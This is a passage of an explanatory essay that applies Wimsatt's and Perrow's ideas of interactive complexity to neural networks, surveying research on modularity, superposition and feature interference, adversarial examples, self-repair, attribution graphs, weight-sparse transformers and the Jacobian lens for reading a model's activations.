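Even a system with real parts may not have a single correct list of them. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, builds on a distinction that the biologist Richard Levins drew in 1970. In an aggregate system, the properties of the whole are totals or averages of the properties of the parts. In a composed system, the arrangement of the parts matters. An electronic oscillator, for instance, contains a capacitor, a resistor and an inductor (a coil), none of which oscillates by itself. But an engineer can still learn what each part of such a system does by studying it alone. In an evolved system, the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to decide what they are.

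Wimsatt's idea of interactional complexity applies to evolved systems. Such a system may have several correct but partial descriptions that divide it into different parts, and a full explanation has to trace causes from the parts in one description to the parts in another. Despite the similar name, the idea differs from Perrow's, because Wimsatt defines it without reference to plans, failures or operators.

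His main biological example is the set of genes in a population. Biologists can divide it into single genes, chromosomes, or gametes (eggs and sperm), and which division is adequate depends on how the genes interact. The table shows how many independent equations it takes to predict the evolution of one gene when ten genes vary and each has two versions. It is adapted from figures that Wimsatt extended from the geneticist Richard Lewontin.

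| What the biologist can assume | What the equations follow | Equations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that simplifies the problem | Complete genetic types of individuals | 524,799 |
| Gametes pair at random | Types of gamete | 1,023 |
| Also, versions of different genes occur together only by chance | The frequency of each of the ten genes | 10 |
| Also, the genes' effects on fitness simply add up | The frequency of the one gene | 1 |

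The single gene is a convenient part for someone who wrongly assumes that genes' effects add up. Wimsatt warns that scientists tend to treat the units that give the simplest equations as the real ones and then claim that nothing else matters. He also points out that effects may add up only against a particular background. For example, several genes might each add a little pigment to an eye, but only if many other genes have already produced an eye.

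The same caution applies to experiments on networks. The effects of disabling two neurons might add up on one set of inputs but not on another. Researchers can also divide the same network into layers, neurons, groups with strong connections, or features and circuits. If features share neurons, as they often do, the division into features doesn't match the division into neurons. The network is interactionally complex in Wimsatt's sense only if causes also run between parts in different divisions, so that nobody could explain its behaviour using a single division.

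But a part that does several jobs is still a part. *Parts as proxies*, a paper on biological complexity, accepts that one part of an organism may serve several functions, but argues that organisms with more kinds of parts generally have more functions. Parts of designed systems can also have more than one role. The heat exchanger in Perrow's chemical plant belongs to both of the stages it connects, so dividing the plant by equipment doesn't match dividing it by stage. His theory can evidently handle some mismatches of this kind, although a plant's engineers know about them and can mark them on a diagram.

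### Looking for modules in trained networks

Whether networks divide into parts of Simon's kind is something that researchers can measure. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links between them. They looked for groups of neurons with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest. Their measure, called the normalised cut, is

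n-cut = Σ (strength of the links leaving a group) / (total strength of the links at its neurons)

where the sum runs over the groups. If the links at a group's neurons have a total strength of 10, and links with a strength of 2 lead outside, that group contributes 0.2. A lower total means a cleaner division.

Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than networks with random starting weights, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same overall mix of large and small weights. This suggests that training tended to group the strong weights as well as make some weights bigger, although nobody had asked for groups. Filan and colleagues found that they could encourage this grouping during training, with little loss of accuracy in simple networks.

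The result shows that modules can form without design, but comparison with random networks is a weak test. A network can divide more cleanly than a random one and still have far too many links between its groups to be nearly decomposable. The size of a weight also doesn't show how much it affects the network, since a large weight has no effect when the neuron feeding it is inactive. And a group of strongly linked neurons need not have a single function that a person could name.

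Satvik Golechha and colleagues later also divided already trained networks into clusters, in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability* (2025), but found the clusters highly entangled. They then trained image classifiers, small transformers and language models with an added loss term that penalised connections between clusters. These networks became more modular, and their circuits were smaller and overlapped less. Separate parts thus seem possible for at least some tasks, but ordinary training does not reliably produce them.

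Training of this kind, like training that leaves most connections at zero, also changes what "unplanned" can mean. The developers still don't choose what each cluster does, but they have decided that the clusters should have little effect on one another. A strong interaction between two clusters would therefore depart from the developers' plan, much as HP-41C users departed from the designers' plan when they got past the barrier in the calculator's memory.

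## Do features that share neurons interact as Perrow describes?

A group of neurons is awkward to treat as one part of a network if the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each does several unrelated jobs. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that some neurons in the networks they had studied matched a single feature, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

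One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the layer's activations and the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because a later layer that reads one feature also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Unrelated features could then affect one another, much as two stages of a chemical plant do when they share a heat exchanger.

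### Storing more features than neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Its activations are two numbers, which one can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Each feature has its own arrow, and when several features are active the arrows add up:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

Here h is the layer's activation, xᵢ is how strongly feature i is present, and wᵢ is its arrow, of length one. To read feature i, a later layer takes the dot product of wᵢ and h, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. This gives

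wᵢ·h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The sum is the interference. The dot product of two arrows of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so features at right angles don't interfere. But a sheet of paper has room for only two arrows at right angles, and a layer of m neurons has room for only m. Any further feature must overlap with at least one other.

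Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ(Wx) + b)

where the columns of W are the features' arrows, b holds the constants, and ReLU is the function that replaces anything negative with zero. They made up the data, so that each feature was absent with a set probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. With five features and two neurons, the result depended on how sparse the features were, meaning how seldom they occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

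Sparse features can share neurons because few of them are active at once, so little interference builds up. The ReLU then removes any negative interference, and if the bias b is negative, it removes small positive interference as well. When Elhage and colleagues left out the ReLU, their networks never stored more features than they had neurons, however sparse the features were. Larger layers can store many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

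### Five features and two neurons

The pentagon has five arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order. In this example, each feature is either absent (0) or fully present (1), and b is −0.309 for all of them. The dot product of two neighbouring arrows is cos 72°, or 0.309, and the dot product of any other two is cos 144°, or −0.809. Each feature's reading is its arrow's dot product with the activation, minus 0.309, or zero if the result is negative.

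| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a feature is present alone, only its own reading is above zero. The subtraction would leave that reading below 1, but the arrows in Elhage and colleagues' trained pentagons were longer than 1, which made up the difference. Two neighbouring features present together are also read correctly.

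When features 1 and 3 are both present, they cancel each other. The output for each is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes zero. Feature 2 is absent, but it picks up 0.309 from each of them, so its output is 0.618 − 0.309 = 0.309. The same happens with any two features that aren't neighbours, so five of the ten pairs fail. If each feature is independently present in 1 per cent of inputs, a failing pair occurs about once in 2,000 inputs. Testing the features one at a time would not reveal these failures.

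A better way of reading the layer wouldn't necessarily help. The arrows of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the arrow of feature 2. If features can have any strength, features 1 and 3 together therefore produce the same activation as feature 2 alone at strength 0.618, and no later layer can tell the two cases apart. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with three arrows 120 degrees apart, where all three features together produce the same activation as none.

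The features also interact according to the measure I = y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀. Feature 2's output is 0 when features 1 and 3 are both absent, 0 when only one is present, and 0.309 when both are present, so I is 0.309. Without the ReLU, the four outputs would be −0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309, and I would be zero. The ReLU filters out interference, but it also makes these features interact, because it hides the effect of each one unless both are present. In this way it is a little like the safety features that Maas, following Perrow, warns can add interactions of their own.

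### Is this a common-mode connection?

The two neurons represent five features, much as one heat exchanger may serve two stages of a plant. In both cases, sharing saves resources and usually does no harm. In the pentagon, a rare combination of features causes the trouble, and the symptoms are misleading because an observer would see one feature that is absent and miss two that are present.

However, nothing in the layer has failed, which rules out a system accident but not a complex interaction. A shared heat exchanger disrupts both stages when it breaks, whereas the neurons in the pentagon compute correctly and features 1 and 3 are ordinary. Perrow's mark of proximity may fit better. Oil reached the engines of the *Dauntless Colocotronis* because the oil tank was next to the pump room, and feature 2 gives a false reading because its arrow lies between two others.

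A second difference is that training has already taken the interference into account. In the example, keeping two features at right angles and dropping the other three would give an average squared error of 0.03 per input, since each dropped feature is present 1 per cent of the time and adds a squared error of 1 when it is. The pentagon's average error is about 0.006, of which the failing pairs account for only about 0.001. Minimising average error therefore favours the pentagon, even with its failing pairs.

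Elhage and colleagues also found that training reduced the damage by arranging features according to how often they occurred together. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes their interference, while those that always did ended up at right angles when there was room. In a further experiment, one neuron carried two features so that the first strongly disturbed the second. Whenever this would have happened, another neuron pushed the second feature's reading far below zero, and the ReLU removed the disturbance.

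This makes interference less dangerous on average, but no person took part in the calculation, so nobody is more likely to expect or understand the interference. The loss also doesn't reflect what someone relying on feature 2 might do after a false reading, unless the developers build that into the objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones. The arrangement is also fitted to the training data, so if features 1 and 3 began to occur together often after the network's release, previously rare errors would become common.

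Interference might also average out in a large network. Two random directions in a layer of m neurons typically overlap by about 1/√m, which for 4,096 neurons is 1/64, or 0.016. Suppose 50 other features are active at full strength. Their contributions will differ in sign, so the total will typically be about √50/64, or 0.11, and a modest negative constant could remove most of that. This is only a rough guide because trained directions aren't random, but it suggests that no single pair of features matters much in a wide layer. An error would need many small effects to point the same way, whereas Perrow's accidents depended on a few particular faults. If all 50 contributions had the same sign, the total would be 0.78, which could easily affect a later layer as if the feature itself were active.

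### What polysemantic neurons show

Some trained networks have so many directions that some must overlap. Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the language model Llama 3 8B uses a list of 4,096 numbers to score more than 128,000 possible text fragments. The image classifier ResNet-18 uses 512 numbers to score 1,000 categories. Each fragment or category has its own direction, and there are too many for all of them to be at right angles to each other.

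The evidence is less direct inside the network, where nobody has a list of the features. Shi and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gurnee and colleagues examined the Pythia family of language models. Neurons in the early layers responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. This is expected if features are spread over shared neurons. But the researchers did not try to show that there were more features than neurons, and the compound might itself have been a combination of finer features.

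Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to detect a single feature, such as French text. Disabling one of these raised the loss by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. Perhaps other parts of the larger model could detect the same feature, in which case disabling a neuron that looks specialised may have little effect.

Neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both features' directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that neurons could become polysemantic even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. Random starting weights sometimes drew several features towards the same neuron, and some kinds of training left them there.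 Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Counting polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor way to estimate how many features interfere.

### Interference measured in a trained model

To look for interference directly, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters on English text and computer code (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, 2026). They multiplied its weights together to find the direct effect of each text fragment, position and feature on the features and outputs it could reach. This gave about 331 million connections, all of which had to pass through a running list of only 256 numbers.

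In one example from Turner and colleagues, the model should predict "E" after the fragment "IN" in the word ACETYLCHOLINE. But the strongest direct connection from "IN" was to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. They conclude that this connection was a by-product of compression, since there would have been no reason to make it strong if training could have set each connection separately.

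The model still got the word right. Information could reach the output by three routes: directly from the current fragment, through the layer that carries information between positions, and through the layer of neurons. Each route on its own favoured a different wrong continuation ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three gave "E" a fairly high score, so the interference averaged out and "E" had the highest combined score.

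Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each connection changed the model's output and whether it raised or lowered the loss. Harmful connections occurred at every strength, but the ones that affected the output most were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least influential 70 per cent raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3 at the end of training. So interference did this model little harm on ordinary text.

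That is good evidence that training keeps interference under control on text like the training data. It is weaker evidence about unusual inputs, because a connection counts as unimportant if the inputs that would make it matter hardly ever occur. The position of the oil tank on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have seemed unimportant by the same test on most of the ship's voyages. Turner and colleagues also mention earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot, in which many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of text fragments. The researchers suspected that these connections were interference too, but had no further evidence.

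Such connections also make a network hard to interpret, regardless of how much harm they do. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the problem as central to understanding a model in general rather than one example at a time. A researcher who saw the strong link from "IN" to "utions" might reasonably look for its purpose, even though it has none.

### Adversarial examples

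An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong, like the photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon. One possible explanation is interference between features. A feature's reading includes small contributions from many other features, which mostly cancel on natural inputs. An attacker can alter the input so that these contributions all have the same sign, like those of the 50 features that added up to 0.78.

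Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition, in which features share neurons, makes toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They allowed attacks to change an input by up to a tenth of the average input size. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely followed the number of features per neuron. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition explains attacks on real networks, because there are other plausible theories, such as Ilyas and colleagues' argument that attacks exploit patterns invisible to the human eye.

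*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports later toy experiments in which vulnerability again rose and fell almost exactly with a measure of features per neuron. Gorton and Lewis also compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18. The versions that resisted attacks better had activations that were easier to reconstruct from a few features at a time, which might mean they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is "at least one causal factor" in adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, since activations could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

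Stevinson and colleagues used artificial tasks in which they could use the network's weights to calculate the most damaging small change to an input. The attacks they found by the usual search method were very close to the calculated ones. An attack on one network also worked on another when their features were arranged similarly. The success rate of these transferred attacks rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the data forced separately trained networks towards the same arrangement. When a network had as many neurons as features, the features ended up at right angles to each other and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

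This is strong evidence that interference can cause adversarial examples, at least in small networks. The evidence about larger networks is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues found that narrowing the layer before the output in small image transformers made attacks match the pattern of interference more closely. But Bereska and colleagues, in a 2025 study that Shi and colleagues review, found that the estimated number of features in use sometimes rose when training made a network more robust. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, we would expect that number to fall.

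An attacker deliberately searches for a harmful combination, whereas Perrow's theory concerns accidents, in which the combination arises by chance. Dozens of small effects are very unlikely to line up in a natural input. Adversarial examples therefore show that harmful interactions are possible in a network, but not that people will run into them in normal use.

### Computing with shared neurons

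The features discussed so far share only storage, and their interactions would matter more if they also shared neurons during computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. Without sharing, each input needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 inputs exactly. When the inputs were very sparse, the network used every neuron for many inputs and computed useful approximations.

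Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how a layer could check, for every pair of features, whether both are present. In their design, each neuron takes input from a random selection of features and becomes active if at least two of them are present. To check for features A and B together, a later layer averages the activations of all the neurons that take input from both. Other pairs activate some of those neurons, but seldom most of them, so the average is usually close to correct.

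A million features make about 500 billion pairs, but the number of neurons needed for m features grows only as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Shi and colleagues calculate that in one version of the result these factors come to about 25 billion for a million features, so we can learn little from the design about networks of practical size.

Small errors could also build up from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues solve this by adding layers that restore each value to nearly 0 or 1 before the next step. In Perrow's terms, these layers would loosen the coupling by stopping a small disturbance before it spread. But the design is theoretical, and it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such layers.

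Neurons can also share only a limited amount of computation. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for certain families of logical tasks, the number of results a network can compute grows no faster than roughly the square of the number of neurons. Storing results requires far fewer neurons, and the number a layer can hold may grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

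Researchers have found it harder to establish whether training finds shared computations than whether such computations are possible. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply the ReLU function to 100 separate inputs. The network did better than one that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show that it used the same neurons to compute ReLU for different inputs. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task accidentally included a mixture of the inputs. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

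Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repeated the task without the mixture. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each input then used between five and seven neurons, and each neuron served between ten and twelve inputs. They also moved one input's pattern of activity onto the neurons that served another. The output moved to the second input in every pair they tried, so the network was using the shared patterns to compute its outputs.

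The developers' choice of loss can therefore determine whether a network's features share neurons at all. It isn't clear which of these cases large language model training more closely resembles.

### Are features the right parts?

All this assumes that a network's parts are features and that each feature is a single direction. Elhage and colleagues had trouble defining a feature. They defined it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to a network that nobody has built. They didn't want to count every function of the input, because "cat plus car" would then be as good a feature as "cat". They also didn't want to require that people could understand a feature, because a network might discover something that people haven't.

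Networks represent some concepts with more than one direction. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represented the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Altering the position on the circle changed a model's answers to simple questions about dates. Monday and Tuesday overlap because they are next to each other in the week. An analyst who treated each day as a separate feature would record this overlap as interference, even though it is useful information. Prieto and colleagues have also shown in toy networks that related features can overlap in ways that help the network reconstruct both.

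The one-layer model raises a more general doubt about whether some of the apparent interactions come from the choice of parts. Turner and colleagues estimated that roughly half of the model's 331 million connections were helpful on average. Even by a stricter test, tens of millions remained, many more than the model's 2.9 million parameters. They suspect that they chose the wrong units and that the model would look much simpler in others, for instance if text fragments were grouped by language or part of speech. Similarly, in Wimsatt's example of genes, the number of equations depended on the units that the biologist followed.

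Superposition may also explain less of a network's entanglement than its prominence suggests. Elhage and colleagues could remove it from the toy networks by penalising activity in the shared layer, though this raised the loss. They propose that a network with superposition is a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. That larger network would still have circuits, and its features would still affect one another wherever the task required it. Nobody would have planned those interactions either, and some could be unexpected and hard to follow even though no two features shared a neuron.

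## Can people follow the interactions inside a network?

Perrow's definition of interactive complexity depends partly on whether people can see an interaction and understand it while there is still time to act. The definition does not require that the interaction stay unexplained after study. Perrow counted Three Mile Island as a normal accident although investigators later explained it. Whether people can understand the interactions inside a neural network, even after study, is still an open question.

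### Seeing numbers and seeing interactions

A network's developers can read every weight and activation, but customers of a company that keeps its weights private see only the answers. One obstacle to following the interactions is the number of values. Reading GPT-3's 175 billion weights at one per second would take a person about 5,500 years, although a computer can search them quickly.

Another obstacle is that developers can't read an interaction directly from the numbers inside a network. Two parts interact when the effect of one depends on the other, and a single run doesn't show what would have happened if either had been different. Developers therefore have to change something and run the network again. They can do this for any two parts in moments, which nobody could safely do with a reactor, but they can't try every combination. A ten-word sentence contains 1,023 different groups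 of one or more words, a twenty-word sentence over a million, and a 300-word page more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Whether people can follow the interactions depends partly on how many of these groups matter.

### How many interactions matter?

One way to count them uses the Harsanyi interaction, which comes from game theory. Let v(T) be the network's score for some answer when only the inputs in group T are present and the experimenter has replaced the rest with neutral values. The interaction of a group S is

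I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every group T within S, including S itself and the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The alternating signs remove whatever the smaller groups already account for.

Suppose a network scores how likely a text is to be about food. The score is 0 when the text contains neither "hot" nor "dog", 0.1 when it contains only one of them, and 0.9 when it contains both. Each word alone has an effect of 0.1, and the interaction of the pair is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7. These three effects add up to the full score of 0.9.

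They add up in this way for any network and any masked version of the input, because the formula only rewrites 2ⁿ scores as 2ⁿ effects. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes the stronger claim that nearly all of these effects are close to zero in a well-trained network. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in networks trained on images, three-dimensional shapes and tables of data. It also proves that the pattern must occur if no interaction involves more than some fixed number of inputs, the network's average confidence rises as experimenters mask less of the input, and its confidence does not fall too far when they mask some of it. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports the same pattern in eleven language models.

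The first condition rules out interactions among large groups of inputs, which eliminates most of the possible interactions before the other conditions apply. In a twenty-word sentence, a limit of three words per group leaves 1,350 possible interactions and removes more than 99.8 per cent. Ren and colleagues defend this condition by showing that interactions among many inputs were close to zero in three language models, and by arguing that a pattern that needed a hundred inputs at once would be of little use. They admit that there are exceptions. A network that decides whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones would break the conditions, since changing any digit can reverse the answer.

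The proof also relies on averages over the many ways of masking an input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026), which develops the theory further, notes that this averaging can usually smooth out anomalies in a network's outputs. The smoothing helps the proof, but a safety engineer would want to know about an anomaly in even one combination. Perrow thought the great majority of interactions were linear even in the most dangerous plants, so a network could have very few strong interactions and still have some complex ones.

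More importantly, these interactions are between inputs. From the figure of 0.7, an engineer can tell that "hot" and "dog" count for more together than separately, but not which features or layers combined them. The result makes it more plausible that people could learn which words jointly affect an answer, but it leaves open whether they could follow how the network gets from those words to the answer.

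### Parts that cover for one another

Researchers often study the inside of a network by disabling a part and seeing what changes. This can mislead them, because other parts may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled one layer of a language model and found that a later layer made up for much of what was lost, an effect they called self-repair.

They illustrate it with a toy model whose output is

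y = x + f

where x is the contribution of an early part and f that of a later one. Normally x equals the input u. In self-repair, f is 0 as long as x equals u, but becomes u if something has changed x. Suppose u is 5. The output is normally 5 + 0, and after someone disables the early part it is 0 + 5. A researcher who saw no change might conclude that the early part did nothing. The output would also stay the same if f were always −x, so that the later part erased whatever the early part contributed, but then it would be 0 in both cases. McGrath and colleagues say that both patterns are good models of what they saw in real language models.

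Disabling both parts reveals the interaction. The output is normally 5, stays at 5 when either the early or the later part is disabled, and falls to 0 when both are disabled, so the interaction term is 0 − 5 − 5 + 5 = −5. Disabling one part at a time would suggest that neither matters. If there were many possible backups, a researcher would have to disable the right combination to find the interaction.

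Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, varied between prompts and sometimes overshot. Nobody installed these backups, so researchers can't find them on a drawing as engineers can find a plant's backup pumps. But the self-repair in these experiments occurred after a researcher disabled part of the model, which doesn't happen when people use a chatbot, so it is better evidence that networks are hard to study than that they are likely to go wrong.

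### Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

Because so many neurons are polysemantic, researchers use sparse dictionaries to look for features. They train a second network to describe the first one's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Its loss is

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (penalty for active entries)

where a larger λ makes the description shorter but less accurate. People then label each entry, for example as "Texas", by reading the texts that activate it.

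*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a kind of dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take the network's activations at one layer and predict the output of the neurons in that layer and later ones, so they can replace the neurons. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features. About 235 were active for each fragment of text, and the reconstruction error was about 22 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a smaller model with features, the most likely next fragment matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

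An attribution graph uses these features to trace how a model reached one fragment of its answer. Researchers first run the prompt through the model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position in the text takes from earlier ones. They hold these patterns fixed and replace the neurons with features. They then add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the features' output and the neurons', so that the final answer matches exactly. For each pair of connected features, they calculate

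effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature were 0.5, its effect on that feature would be 2. The effects on a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if the total passes a threshold.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning program cuts the number of features by about a factor of ten and keeps roughly 80 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram. Because the diagram describes a stand-in for the model, they then test it by suppressing features in the original model.

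One reason the effects add up so neatly is that the researchers fixed the attention patterns. In normal operation, a feature can also alter the effects of other features by changing where the model takes information from, and the graph leaves those interactions out.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that favoured naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features activated features that favoured "Austin". The model combined this two-step route with a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

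Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that favoured capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing that group made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model weren't using the intermediate step.

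Nobody at Anthropic planned this sequence, but anyone can understand it from a diagram. By Perrow's test for complexity, it is immediately comprehensible if we count from when someone sees the diagram, but not if we count from when the model answers. Perrow was concerned with people who had to act during the event, so counting from the answer is closer to what he meant. But the sequence does not contradict anything a reasonable person would have expected, so it is a poor example of an unexpected interaction.

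Addition is less straightforward. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to find the last digit and others to estimate the size of the sum, then combined the results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98. The final 8 makes some sense, because 9 + 9 is 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 in 59 should have given an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. So a natural prediction about one change was wrong, even for two-digit addition and with a detailed graph.

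### What the graphs leave out

These are some of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They conclude that an accurate description of the model's mechanisms would apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

Fixed attention patterns cause some of the failures. Given a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had picked out that option. In another case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.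 The dictionary's training data probably included little text of that kind. This is a serious weakness for work on accidents, because people most need an explanation when inputs are unusual.

The graphs also show only active features. A feature may matter because something suppressed it, but a researcher has to guess which of the millions of inactive features to check. The stand-in may also work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. A graph is therefore less reliable for long chains of interactions than for short ones, and Perrow's accidents usually involved long chains.

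Some of this may improve with better tools, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model. *ADAG* (2026) describes a program that automatically draws attribution graphs, groups their features and describes the groups. It was tested on questions about state capitals, because earlier researchers had found a similar two-step route in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with public weights. Automatic descriptions could save a lot of time, but someone still has to know whether to trust them, since a description can be prompt and readable but wrong, as the relief valve indicator was at Three Mile Island.

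### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections.

They compared these sparse models with ordinary dense ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance fell sharply. The rest of the model evidently did not compensate, so self-repair was not a serious problem for these tasks.

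This comes close to testing whether networks are hard to understand because of their interactions, and the smaller circuits support the idea that a dense network's connections are part of the difficulty. But a small circuit can still be hard to explain, and the tasks were simple. Gao and colleagues also found that they could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by adding connections.

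*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models it examines can be explained one at a time. The same isn't true of dense models, where one weight may contribute differently to many circuits. So the answer to the third question, whether people can understand the interactions after study, depends on how developers trained the network.

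Most people use dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. A researcher could then study a sparse version of the dense model's computation. As with the transcoder, though, the researcher would need to check that the sparse model gets its answers in the same way as the dense one.

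### Reading a model while it runs

None of these methods is much help to someone who has to decide quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic published a much faster technique called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It turns a layer's activations into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to produce, either next or later.

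To build it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes at each layer affected the model's final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. If h is the layer's activations and W is the table that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into scores for words, the reading is

scores = W × (J × h)

apart from some rescaling. Someone who has built the tables once can produce a reading with little more than one multiplication per layer.

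In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". Neither number appeared in what the model wrote. In other tests, they changed the activations to see whether what the lens read affected the model's answers. They split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens could read, which made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. Swapping one concept's readable part for another's brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent account of the method, includes a small reproduction on a model with public weights.

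This comes closest to letting people follow a network as it runs, but it reveals concepts rather than interactions. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight". These words suggest what the model is working on but don't show how the concepts are connected.

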